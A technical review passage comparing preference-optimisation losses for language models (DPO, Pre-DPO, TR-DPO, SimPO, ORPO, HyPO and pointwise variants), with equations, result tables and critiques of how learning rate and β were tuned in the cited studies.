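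The choice of reference should matter much less at a low β, because the pairs start with nearly equal weights whichever reference is used. For the Mistral model, results with the three references were within 2 points of each other at β = 0.01 but differed by up to 8.6 points at β = 0.1.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference must be compatible with the model being trained, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. The Mistral model did best with the Mistral reference, and Tülu 2, which is based on Llama 2, did best with the Llama 3 reference. But Tülu 2's gain with Llama 3, from 10.5% to 11.2%, is within sampling error. The stronger evidence is that the Mistral reference never improved Tülu 2 and made it collapse at β = 0.1, where Tülu 2's own reference worked well.

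Four combinations of models are too few to establish what makes two models compatible. Llama 3 70B shares a developer with Llama 2 7B but is ten times larger and uses a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The different tokenizers don't prevent DPO from using the two models together, since it needs only the log-probability of the whole answer. The results for the Mistral model with Llama 3 also go up and down as β falls, which suggests the runs were unstable or the grid was too coarse. The loss uses only the reference's margins on the training pairs, so correlating them with the other model's margins would test compatibility with little compute.

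### Training twice with Pre-DPO

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues used their best DPO-trained Mistral model as the reference and trained the original SFT model again. The win rate rose from 16.24% to 16.75%, a difference within the sampling error, and the best β was again 1.

Pan and colleagues developed this idea into a method, Pre-DPO:

1. Train the SFT model on the preference pairs with DPO or with SimPO, which needs no reference.
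2. Freeze the result and call it the guiding reference.
3. Return to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the guiding reference.

The second run therefore starts with higher weights on the pairs whose margins the first run widened. Pan and colleagues argue that this emphasises pairs the model can learn over those that conflict with the rest of the data.

| Model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO | Best β, DPO | Best β, Pre-DPO |
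|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% | 0.005 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% | 0.005 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% | 0.01 | 0.05 and 0.1 |

The second run improved on the first in all eight cases, by 2.5 points on average. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain this. The two Llama models scored 11.0% and 35.2% after two epochs of ordinary DPO, which used as much compute as Pre-DPO, and 12.5% and 39.3% after Pre-DPO.

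Any single gain of this size could be noise. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback randomly into halves and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each. Ordinary DPO scored 11.6% on one half and 13.9% on the other, a difference nearly as large as the average gain from Pre-DPO. They also report that a guiding reference works better on pairs from its own training data, but only by 1.0 and 0.3 points.

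The theory of DPO accounts for the larger β. If the first run reached its ideal policy, that policy would be the SFT model reweighted by exp(r/β₁). The second run reweights it again by exp(r/β₂), so the two runs together act like a single run with

$$\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{total}}} = \frac{1}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_2}$$

For the Qwen SFT model, β values of 0.005 and 0.2 combine to 0.0049, so the second run adds little movement. A second run at 0.005 would have lowered the combined value to 0.0025, and the policy could then move twice as far from the SFT model. Real runs stop short of their ideal policies, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

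A larger β also makes the guide's weights differ more between pairs. A pair whose margin widened by 20 nats in the first run starts the second with a weight of 0.98 at β = 0.2, but only 0.52 at β = 0.005.

The DPO baselines for the two SFT models may be slightly too weak, because their best β, 0.005, was the lowest value in the search.

### A reference that follows the policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference during a single run. They call the method TR-DPO, after trust-region methods, which restrict each stage of an optimisation to the neighbourhood of the current solution. It has two forms. The soft update mixes the policy's parameters θ into those of the reference,

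$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

and the hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the policy every τ steps:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \theta$$

Each hard update resets every pair's relative margin to 0 and its weight to 1/2. The policy can then move as far from the new reference as it could from the old one. The formula for repeated runs implies that n stretches of training at the same β act like one run at β/n.

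A comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic fits this rule. One epoch has about 1,256 steps, so τ = 512 divides it into three stretches, and β = 0.03 should allow as much movement as ordinary DPO at β = 0.01. At these values, they found the two methods equally far from the SFT model in KL divergence. The match may be partly luck, since the stretches differ in length and the learning rate falls throughout.

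At equal KL divergence, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher than DPO's on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. TR-DPO also kept the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers higher. This is the best evidence that updating the reference does more than lower β, although the ratings covered only 150 prompts and every run used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶.

The paper's explanation is that the loss flattens as the gradient weights shrink, so a model that has started to lower the probability of both answers may not easily recover. Updating the reference restores the curvature. But the reference never affects the direction of a single pair's gradient, so an update mainly strengthens the gradient again in the same direction that lowered both probabilities.

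Gorbatovski and colleagues support their explanation with a tiny recurrent network trained on one preference pair. DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the pair, while TR-DPO shifted it to the chosen sequence. With one pair and small steps of plain gradient descent, however, both methods would follow the same path at different speeds. The difference must therefore come from how far each method moved along that path, the size of the steps or the optimiser. With many pairs, the path can change because updating the reference policy also changes the pairs' relative weights.

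### What updating the reference achieved

GPT-4 compared the answers of Pythia models trained with TR-DPO and with DPO on two tasks, dialogue and summarizing Reddit posts. The models had 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. TR-DPO with hard updates (τ = 512) won more comparisons than it lost in five of the six combinations of model size and task, and with soft updates (α = 0.6) it did so in three.

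The largest of the hard-update gains, which the paper's introduction highlights, was on Reddit summaries with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. TR-DPO won 49.4% of comparisons and lost 41.0%. But with the published batch size and dataset, this run lasted about 573 steps, so the reference changed only once, at step 512. By then the falling learning rate had only about 1.4% of its total sum left. Such a late change is unlikely to have caused a gap of 8 points, and chance is a more plausible explanation. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

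The results for Llama-3-8B are more convincing. Gorbatovski and colleagues first fine-tuned it on conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback for about 478 steps.

| Soft update, α | Win rate | Hard update, τ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.2% | 256 | 20.3% |
| 0.3 | 19.8% | 128 | 21.7% |
| 0.5 | 21.6% | 64 | 24.3% |
| 0.7 | 24.3% | 32 | 27.7% |
| 0.8 | 27.3% | 16 | 26.4% |

They compare these figures with 18.2% for ordinary DPO, which comes from *SimPO*. That baseline started from a different SFT model, which scored 6.2%, while theirs scored 8.5%. The steady rise within their own runs is therefore better evidence than the gap to the baseline. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which starts from a much higher score, the gain was only about 3 points.

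Yuan and colleagues later ran TR-DPO as a baseline. It scored 7.5 and 5.8 points higher than their own DPO runs on the two Llama-3-8B models, and 2.3 and 1.4 points higher on two Mistral models.

According to the paper, the soft update happens at every step, which doesn't quite fit these results. If the policy moves steadily, the reference would then trail it by (1 − α)/α steps, or 9 steps at α = 0.1. Hard updates every 19 steps would give the same average lag. Yet α = 0.1 scored about the same as ordinary DPO, while hard updates every 16 steps (τ = 16) scored 26.4%.

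The soft updates probably happened less often than the paper states. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that mixes the parameters only at fixed intervals. Anyone who copies a value of α also needs to know the interval.

Updating the reference policy too often made training unstable. Llama 3 training became unstable at α = 0.9 and at τ below 16. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was already worse than its DPO-trained version at τ = 64, winning 29.6% of dialogue comparisons and losing 51.0%.

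The likely reason is that when the reference always stays close to the policy, every gradient weight stays near 1/2 and never slows training down. How far the model moves then depends almost entirely on the learning rate and the number of steps. A lower learning rate might make frequent updates to the reference safe, but the paper doesn't test one.

### Losses without a reference

The simplest way to remove the reference is to set m to zero, which leaves

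$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log\pi(y_c|x) - \log\pi(y_r|x))\big)$$

DPO without a reference policy is equivalent to DPO with a reference that assigns every answer the same probability. Liu and colleagues show that the corresponding reinforcement-learning problem rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, instead of closeness to an SFT model.

In their controlled comparison on the Mistral model, each loss used its own best β.

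| What the loss subtracts | Best β | Win rate | Pairs ranked correctly by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the SFT model (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% |
| Nothing | 100 | 12.84% | 69.7% |
| Log-probability under the SFT model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63% | 60.2% |

The reference added 3.4 points here. Liu and colleagues think the plain loss needs a large β because higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. A large β also stops the margins from growing indefinitely. At β = 100, for example, a pair keeps nearly its full weight while the policy ranks it wrongly, but loses nearly all of it once the policy ranks it correctly by a tenth of a nat.

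The loss in the last row divides an answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question. Training with this loss produced answers only 8% longer than DPO's, whereas the plain loss produced answers about twice as long as DPO's. Even a reference probability computed without the question seems to correct for most of the effect of length.

SimPO makes this correction without a second model by averaging over the tokens. If |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, its loss is

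$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r|x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant γ is a target margin that replaces the reference margin and is the same for every pair. With the Mistral settings in *SimPO*, β = 2 and γ = 1.6, a pair's weight drops to 1/2 when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by 0.8 nats.

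Removing the length normalisation lowered the Mistral model's win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% and led to long, repetitive answers. Setting γ to zero instead lowered the win rate to 16.8%.

Neither part of SimPO's loss ties the policy to the SFT model. The SimPO paper attributes the method's low KL divergence to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the general robustness of language models. The learning rate therefore helps keep the policy close to the SFT model, as the reference does in DPO, which may be why the SimPO team warns so emphatically about high rates.

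ORPO keeps the model close to good text in a different way, by adding the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. Let p(y) be the exponential of an answer's average log-probability per token. Then

$$L = -\log p(y_c) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_c)}{1-p(y_c)} - \log\frac{p(y_r)}{1-p(y_r)}\right)$$

The second term compares the odds of the two answers, and λ sets its strength. The first term keeps raising the probability of the chosen answer even after the model ranks the pair correctly, which opposes the fall in chosen probabilities that DPO often causes. The first term also lets ORPO train a pretrained model without a separate SFT stage, although the SimPO paper reports better results when ORPO starts from an SFT model.

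Yuan and colleagues tested whether an SFT term also helps when DPO keeps its reference policy. At the best of the five strengths they tried, adding the term raised the win rate of their Llama-3-8B SFT model from 24.3% to 26.1%.

### Ignoring the reference where it is wrong

HyPO, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose against premature satisfaction, uses the reference only on pairs that it ranks correctly:

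$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\text{policy margin} - \max(0,\ \text{reference margin}))\big)$$

If the reference margin is −50, the pair starts with a weight of 0.99 at β = 0.1 or 0.62 at β = 0.01, instead of 0.5. Pairs that the reference ranks correctly are unaffected.

In a comparison on the Llama-3-8B SFT model, DPO and HyPO both used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and β = 0.01. HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for DPO. Without length control, the gain was larger, from 21.9% to 28.5%, though longer answers may account for part of it.

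The main results use a stronger version of HyPO. Its reference is a model trained with SimPO, and it requires an extra margin of 10 nats on every pair.

| Model | DPO | HyPO, full version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 22.6% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 24.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9% | 49.5% |

Much of the improvement comes from the better reference. Without it, the full version's win rate on the Llama SFT model fell from 34.7% to 29.3%, while removing only the extra margin lowered it to 33.2%. The published ablation doesn't test ordinary DPO with the SimPO-trained reference, which is essentially Pre-DPO, so we can't tell how much the new loss adds once the reference is better. The full version also requires a complete SimPO run first.

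Yuan and colleagues tried only a few settings for the DPO baseline. For each method they trained themselves, they tested learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01 and 0.1, and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. In the Qwen3 grids, the lowest validation loss was a poor guide to chat quality.

The baseline matters because DPO scores vary so much between research groups. For a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned and trained on the same datasets, *SimPO* reports a DPO win rate of 18.2%, 6.1 points below the figure from Yuan and colleagues. That difference is larger than the 4.5 points HyPO gained in the direct comparison.

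### A new reference needs a new β

All of these changes alter how quickly the gradient weights shrink, so a β that suits one reference may not suit another. Comparing references at a fixed β can even rank them wrongly. At β = 0.01, Liu and colleagues got 15.07% with their DPO-trained Mistral model as the reference and 16.25% with the SFT model. With β = 1, the best setting for the DPO-trained reference, the score rose to 16.75%.

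The best learning rate may shift too, but few studies have tested this. Liu and colleagues used one training recipe throughout, and Gorbatovski and colleagues used one learning rate for all their preference training.

Pan and colleagues retuned the learning rate for each reference. They first searched over β at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷, then tried other rates with the two best values of β. When the reference was a model trained with DPO, the best rate stayed the same for the two SFT models but rose from 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the two Instruct models. Since 1 × 10⁻⁶ was the highest rate they tried, the best rate for the Instruct models may be higher.

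## What tuned comparisons of preference methods show

Papers that propose a new preference method usually report that it beats DPO. A poor learning rate or β can lower DPO's score by several points, so the reported gain may come from the new loss or only from better tuning of the new method.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, all methods start from the same model and train on the same pairs. Each method gets the same number of tuning runs, over a range of settings that includes its best one. The final scores come from data that were not used to choose the settings, and runs are repeated with several random seeds to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

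The invented scores below show what happens without a proper search over the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 22 | 15 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 24 | 19 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 21 | 23 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 14 | 26 |

A leads by 5 points when both methods run at 5 × 10⁻⁷, but B leads by 2 when both run at 1 × 10⁻⁶. Over the first three rates, A's best score is 24 and B's is 23. Adding the fourth rate raises B's best to 26 and leaves A's at 24. B's score is still rising at the highest rate, so its best score may be above 26.

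The number of trial runs matters because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose all of a method's settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best score from 12 runs is then about 1.6 points above the true value, and the best from 48 runs is about 2.2 points above.

### The search behind SimPO's lead

*SimPO* suggests that earlier work may have underestimated how much tuning matters, and it tunes its baselines more carefully than most papers do. It searches four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ separately for each method. It uses batches of 128 and one epoch throughout, because these settings worked best in preliminary runs. The table gives the other values tried and the resulting length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

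| Method | Values tried | Mistral 7B, SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B, SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | β: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| ORPO | λ: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | β: 2, 2.5; γ: six values from 0.3 to 1.6 | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

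SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. If the team ran every combination, SimPO had 48 trial runs and DPO had 12. By the calculation above, the extra runs would account for only about 0.6 points of SimPO's lead if chance variation has a standard deviation of 1 point.

The search ranges are a bigger concern. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) later searched lower values of β on similar models in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Their best values for DPO were 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both below the lowest value in the SimPO search.

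The mismatch was larger for IPO, whose loss sets a target for the relative margin Δ:

$$L = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The lowest β in the SimPO search, 0.01, gives a target of 50 nats. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results at 0.001, which gives a target of 500 nats. A run of a few hundred steps may never reach such a target, in which case the learning rate and number of steps largely determine where training ends.

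### Eight methods on one grid

Gorbatovski and colleagues, some of whom also developed TR-DPO, compared eight losses. In the table, ρ is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, and a is the answer's average log-probability per token under the policy. The log-odds o equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p = exp(a). The subscripts c and r mark the chosen and rejected answers.

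| Method | Type | Loss on one pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | −log σ(βρ_c − βρ_r) |
| IPO | pairwise | (ρ_c − ρ_r − 1/(2β))² |
| SimPO | pairwise | −log σ(βa_c − βa_r − γ) |
| ORPO | pairwise | −log σ(βo_c − βo_r) |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | σ(βρ_r) − σ(βρ_c) |
| NCA | pointwise | −log σ(βρ_c) − ½ log σ(−βρ_c) − ½ log σ(−βρ_r) |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | −log σ(ρ_c − ρ_r) + (ρ_c − 1/(2β))² + (ρ_r + 1/(2β))² |
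| ASFT | pointwise | −log σ(βo_c) − log σ(−βo_r) |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes each score up or down separately. Cal-DPO mixes the two, since its first term is pairwise, but the paper classifies it as pointwise.

The versions of ORPO and ASFT in the table differ from the published ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the SFT term from both losses, trained the SFT model in a separate stage, and added the coefficient β.

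In the chat experiments, SFT models trained on the UltraChat dataset were then trained on UltraFeedback pairs for one epoch in batches of 128. Other experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and, with Qwen2.5 models, mathematics problems. The standard grid combined four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ with at least six values of β per method. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

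The next table gives each method's best result. The summarization scores are win rates judged by GPT-4o, the chat scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, and the mathematics scores are average accuracies over six tests.

| Method | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 35.6% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
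| DPO | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

In the SimPO paper, the scores of DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO on the Llama 3 8B SFT model spanned 9.8 points. Here, on Llama 3.1 8B, they are within 1.4 points of each other, and ORPO has moved from last place to first. The base model and the SFT stage also changed, but they changed for all four methods.

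ORPO may have come first by luck. Its three best settings averaged 25.7%, so the second and third must have averaged about 24.4%, almost 4 points below the best. For DPO, IPO and SimPO, each method's three best settings averaged at most 1.1 points below its top score.

There is stronger evidence for a gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. On the 8B model, pairwise methods scored 5.1 points higher on average, and the worst pairwise method beat the best pointwise one by 3.6 points. The order was the same on Mistral 7B, but the gap was smaller, with SimPO (pairwise) at 23.1% and Cal-DPO (pointwise) at 22.5%. The average gap was only 0.5 points on the 3B chat model, and there was no consistent gap on summarization.

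More extensive tuning can't explain the pairwise methods' lead at 8B because, according to the published ranges, they had 7 to 24 settings each, while the pointwise methods had 24 to 36. SimPO had the fewest because the team tested it at only one learning rate, 6 × 10⁻⁷, the value chosen for Llama 3 8B in the SimPO paper. Its best score may therefore be higher than the one reported.

The team also tested the gap statistically by counting how many of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four would produce one as large. At 8B, only one did on each of four chat measures. But this test treats the eight scores as fixed, so it doesn't show how much they would change with new training seeds. The scores are also the best on the grid, so the same AlpacaEval instructions were used for both selection and testing.

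### Many of the best learning rates lay at the edge

This table gives the learning rate behind each method's best result, in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Method | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Chat, Mistral 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| IPO | 10 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| SimPO | 3 | 7 | 6 (only rate) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
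| ORPO | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| APO-Zero | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| NCA | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Cal-DPO | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| ASFT | 3 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The best learning rate varies between methods in every column, so comparing them at one shared rate would have put some at a disadvantage in each experiment. On the 8B chat model, DPO and IPO did best at 1 × 10⁻⁶, while three of the four pointwise methods did best at 3 × 10⁻⁷.

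In 36 of the 47 cases where the study tried more than one learning rate, the best rate was the lowest or highest on the grid. The study therefore doesn't fully meet the requirement that the range contain each method's best setting. Three pointwise methods might do better on the 8B model at rates below 3 × 10⁻⁷, and DPO and IPO might do better above 1 × 10⁻⁶. A 5-point gap probably wouldn't disappear with a wider range, but its size is uncertain. The smaller gaps on Mistral 7B and in mathematics are less likely to hold.

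### ORPO and ASFT after a separate SFT stage

A separate experiment compared the published forms of ORPO and ASFT with the modified ones. It used Llama 3.1 8B and a single dataset, UltraFeedback, whose chosen answers also served as the SFT data.

| Start | Loss | ORPO | ASFT | Best rate, ORPO | Best rate, ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | with SFT term | 14.8% | 14.5% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
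| SFT model | with SFT term | 13.4% | 11.4% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SFT model | without SFT term | 24.1% | 16.4% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

DPO scored 23.4% from the same SFT model, so ORPO caught up with DPO once it had a separate SFT stage and no SFT term. The SimPO comparison used the setup in the middle row, starting ORPO from an SFT model and keeping the SFT term. That setup is the weakest here, which may explain much of ORPO's low ranking in that paper.

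The SFT term is partly redundant. With β = 1, log σ(o) equals log p, so ASFT's preference loss becomes

$$L = -\log p(y_c) - \log\big(1 - p(y_r)\big)$$

Its first part is already the per-token SFT loss on the chosen answer. Adding another SFT term trains the model to imitate UltraFeedback's chosen answers more strongly, and those don't seem to be very good examples. The model trained on them by SFT scored 6.7%, while the one trained on the larger UltraChat dataset scored 10.3%. Matrenok and colleagues also found that imitating the chosen answers made two models worse.

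Tuning β instead of using β = 1 also raised ORPO's score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3 on the 8B chat model. On Reddit summaries, ORPO gained 7.0 points and ASFT gained 43.4.

The best learning rates were 12 to 20 times higher when training started from the base model than when it started from the SFT model without the SFT term. A base model still has to learn to answer questions, which takes larger changes. The exact ratio is uncertain because the searches didn't overlap. The search from the base model covered 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵, and the search from the SFT model covered 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶.

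Using a learning rate meant for base models on an instruction-tuned model can harm it. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ORPO at the recommended rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, which significantly lowered its performance in mathematics. They then tried 5 × 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻⁸, all of which gave usable models. The recommended rate probably failed because ORPO was designed for base models, while this model had already had extensive instruction training.

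### Why pairwise losses might do better

Suppose training has lowered the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the reference by 10 nats (ρ_c = −10) and the rejected answer's by 30 (ρ_r = −30). At β = 0.1, DPO gives this pair a weight of only 0.119 because the relative margin is already 20 nats. The pointwise loss −log σ(βρ_c) − log σ(−βρ_r) still pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with a weight of 0.73.

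Pointwise losses therefore act directly against the fall in chosen probabilities that DPO allows. Their lower scores suggest that preventing this fall isn't worth much for general chat, which agrees with the view of Razin and colleagues that displacement is often harmless there. (This connection is an inference, not a claim in either paper.)

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses to the model's limited capacity. Some prompts have higher scores than others across all their answers. Pairwise losses ignore this shared part of the score, while pointwise losses use capacity to remove it. On very easy tasks, the model has enough capacity to remove it and still learn which answers are better. On very hard tasks, they argue, the model lacks the capacity to remove it at all, so the two types of loss again do about equally well.

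The test used tiny networks and artificial data, with results averaged over 1,000 seeds for each setting. The two types of loss performed equally well when the data had no shared part. When the data had a shared part, the gap between the losses was clearest in networks with three hidden units and disappeared in those with more than four.

The explanation is harder to test on real models. The paper treats Reddit summaries as easy, chat with the 3B model as hard and chat with the 8B model as intermediate, but it has no measure of difficulty that would predict these labels before training. Scores near the floor or ceiling could also hide a gap, but that doesn't fully explain the results, because pointwise methods achieved 92% of the pairwise methods' improvement over the SFT model at 3B and 71% at 8B.

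The cleanest evidence comes from using the same score in both kinds of loss, pairwise and pointwise. With a score from the AlphaPO method, the 14B model reached 31.6% on mathematics with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise loss. With a score based on the forward KL divergence, it reached 28.4% and 27.5%. But the 14B runs used only one learning rate per score, so they don't show whether each loss had its best rate.

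The forward-KL results also limit the paper's second conclusion, that the choice of score matters less than the type of loss. Both forward-KL versions did worse than all eight main methods. Replacing DPO's score with the forward-KL score lowered performance by 4.4 points, while switching from a pairwise to a pointwise loss lowered it by 0.9. The conclusion holds for the choice between log ratios and log-odds, but not for every score.

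### Does a loss without coefficients need tuning?

Some methods remove the tuning problem by removing coefficients from the loss. SimPER, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses neither a reference policy nor a β. With p(y) defined as for ORPO, its loss is

$$L = p(y_r) - p(y_c)$$

SimPER's loss is "hyperparameter-free", which shortens the search, but a training run still needs a learning rate, a batch size and a number of epochs. As with SimPO, these settings determine how far the policy moves. A comparison that tunes SimPER's learning rate has to tune the other methods' rates as well.

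Leaving a coefficient out of a loss can amount to fixing its value. The published ORPO loss has no β inside the sigmoid, which is the same as setting β to 1, and tuning β instead improves results. SimPER's loss likewise fixes how the weight on an answer changes during training, which may suit some datasets better than others.

### Differences that may survive tuning

Methods that score similarly on one benchmark can differ more on another. On Mistral 7B, SimPO won 22.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and IPO won 15.9%, although IPO had the higher length-controlled score on AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard's usual score doesn't correct for length, so longer answers could account for some of SimPO's lead.

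*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tests a penalty meant to keep probability on the two recorded answers. It adds this term to length-normalised DPO:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{p(y_c)+p(y_r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c)+p_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)^2$$

The paper calls the result N-DPO and the corresponding version of SimPO N-SimPO. It searched three learning rates per model and selected these:

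| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates tried | 3 × 10⁻⁸, 1 × 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| N-DPO | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SimPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| N-SimPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

On every model, N-DPO performed best at a learning rate about three times DPO's, so using the same rate for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage. The search always selected the highest learning rate tried for N-DPO and the lowest β tried for DPO, so it may have missed the best setting for both. The published ranges allow 45 combinations of settings for N-DPO and 9 for DPO.

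N-DPO's length-controlled win rates were 1.8, 3.3 and 0.9 points above DPO's. These gains are doubtful because the paper reports two different sets of N-DPO scores. The three models score 25.5%, 25.0% and 9.9% in the main comparison, but 22.1%, 29.4% and 8.0% in an appendix. The scores on the older AlpacaEval 1 are identical in both places, so the two sets probably describe the same models. If so, each model's scores differ by more than its claimed gain, with unexplained differences of 1.9 to 4.4 points.

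The effect on other abilities looks larger. DPO lowered the three models' average scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning by 2.8, 3.3 and 1.6 points. N-DPO lowered Mistral's average by 1.0 and raised the other two by 3.0 and 0.7. N-DPO used a higher learning rate than DPO, so a lower rate can't explain its better scores. Length normalisation may explain some of the difference, since the paper doesn't report these tests without the penalty.

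### A method that is easier to tune

Few people can do hundreds of training runs, so a method that does well after three or four attempts may be the better choice even if its best score is no higher. Three randomly chosen settings have a 49% chance of including a good one if a fifth of the method's settings work well, and an 88% chance if half do.

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a length-normalised version of DPO, by training Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with each method and scoring the answers with a reward model. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

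At their best settings, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed similarly. DPO's answers beat the SFT model's in 60.7% of comparisons, LN-DPO's in about 62% and SimPO's in about 64%. SimPO's answers were also 23% shorter than DPO's. DPO's win rate against SimPO was 47.5% when the best runs were compared and 44.3% when the runs at each method's 75th percentile were compared. Across the whole grid, SimPO and LN-DPO scored higher on average than DPO.

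Such averages depend on the range of hyperparameter values tested. The largest β tested was 50 times the smallest for DPO (0.01 to 0.5) but only 2.5 times the smallest for SimPO (1 to 2.5). Ahrabian and colleagues report that many DPO runs failed to learn anything beyond the SFT model. Dropping the highest values of β might remove some of those runs and make DPO look more robust.

However, when Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted their scores against the ratio of learning rate to β, they found that methods with a reference policy generally lost less quality at unsuitable ratios. The reference policy didn't raise the best achievable score.

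In the mathematics experiments by Dokmeci and colleagues, SimPO was sometimes very unstable. On pairs from a tree-search method, it scored 50.6% on the MATH benchmark in its best epoch but averaged only 24.2% over five epochs, compared with DPO's average of 42.8% on the same pairs.

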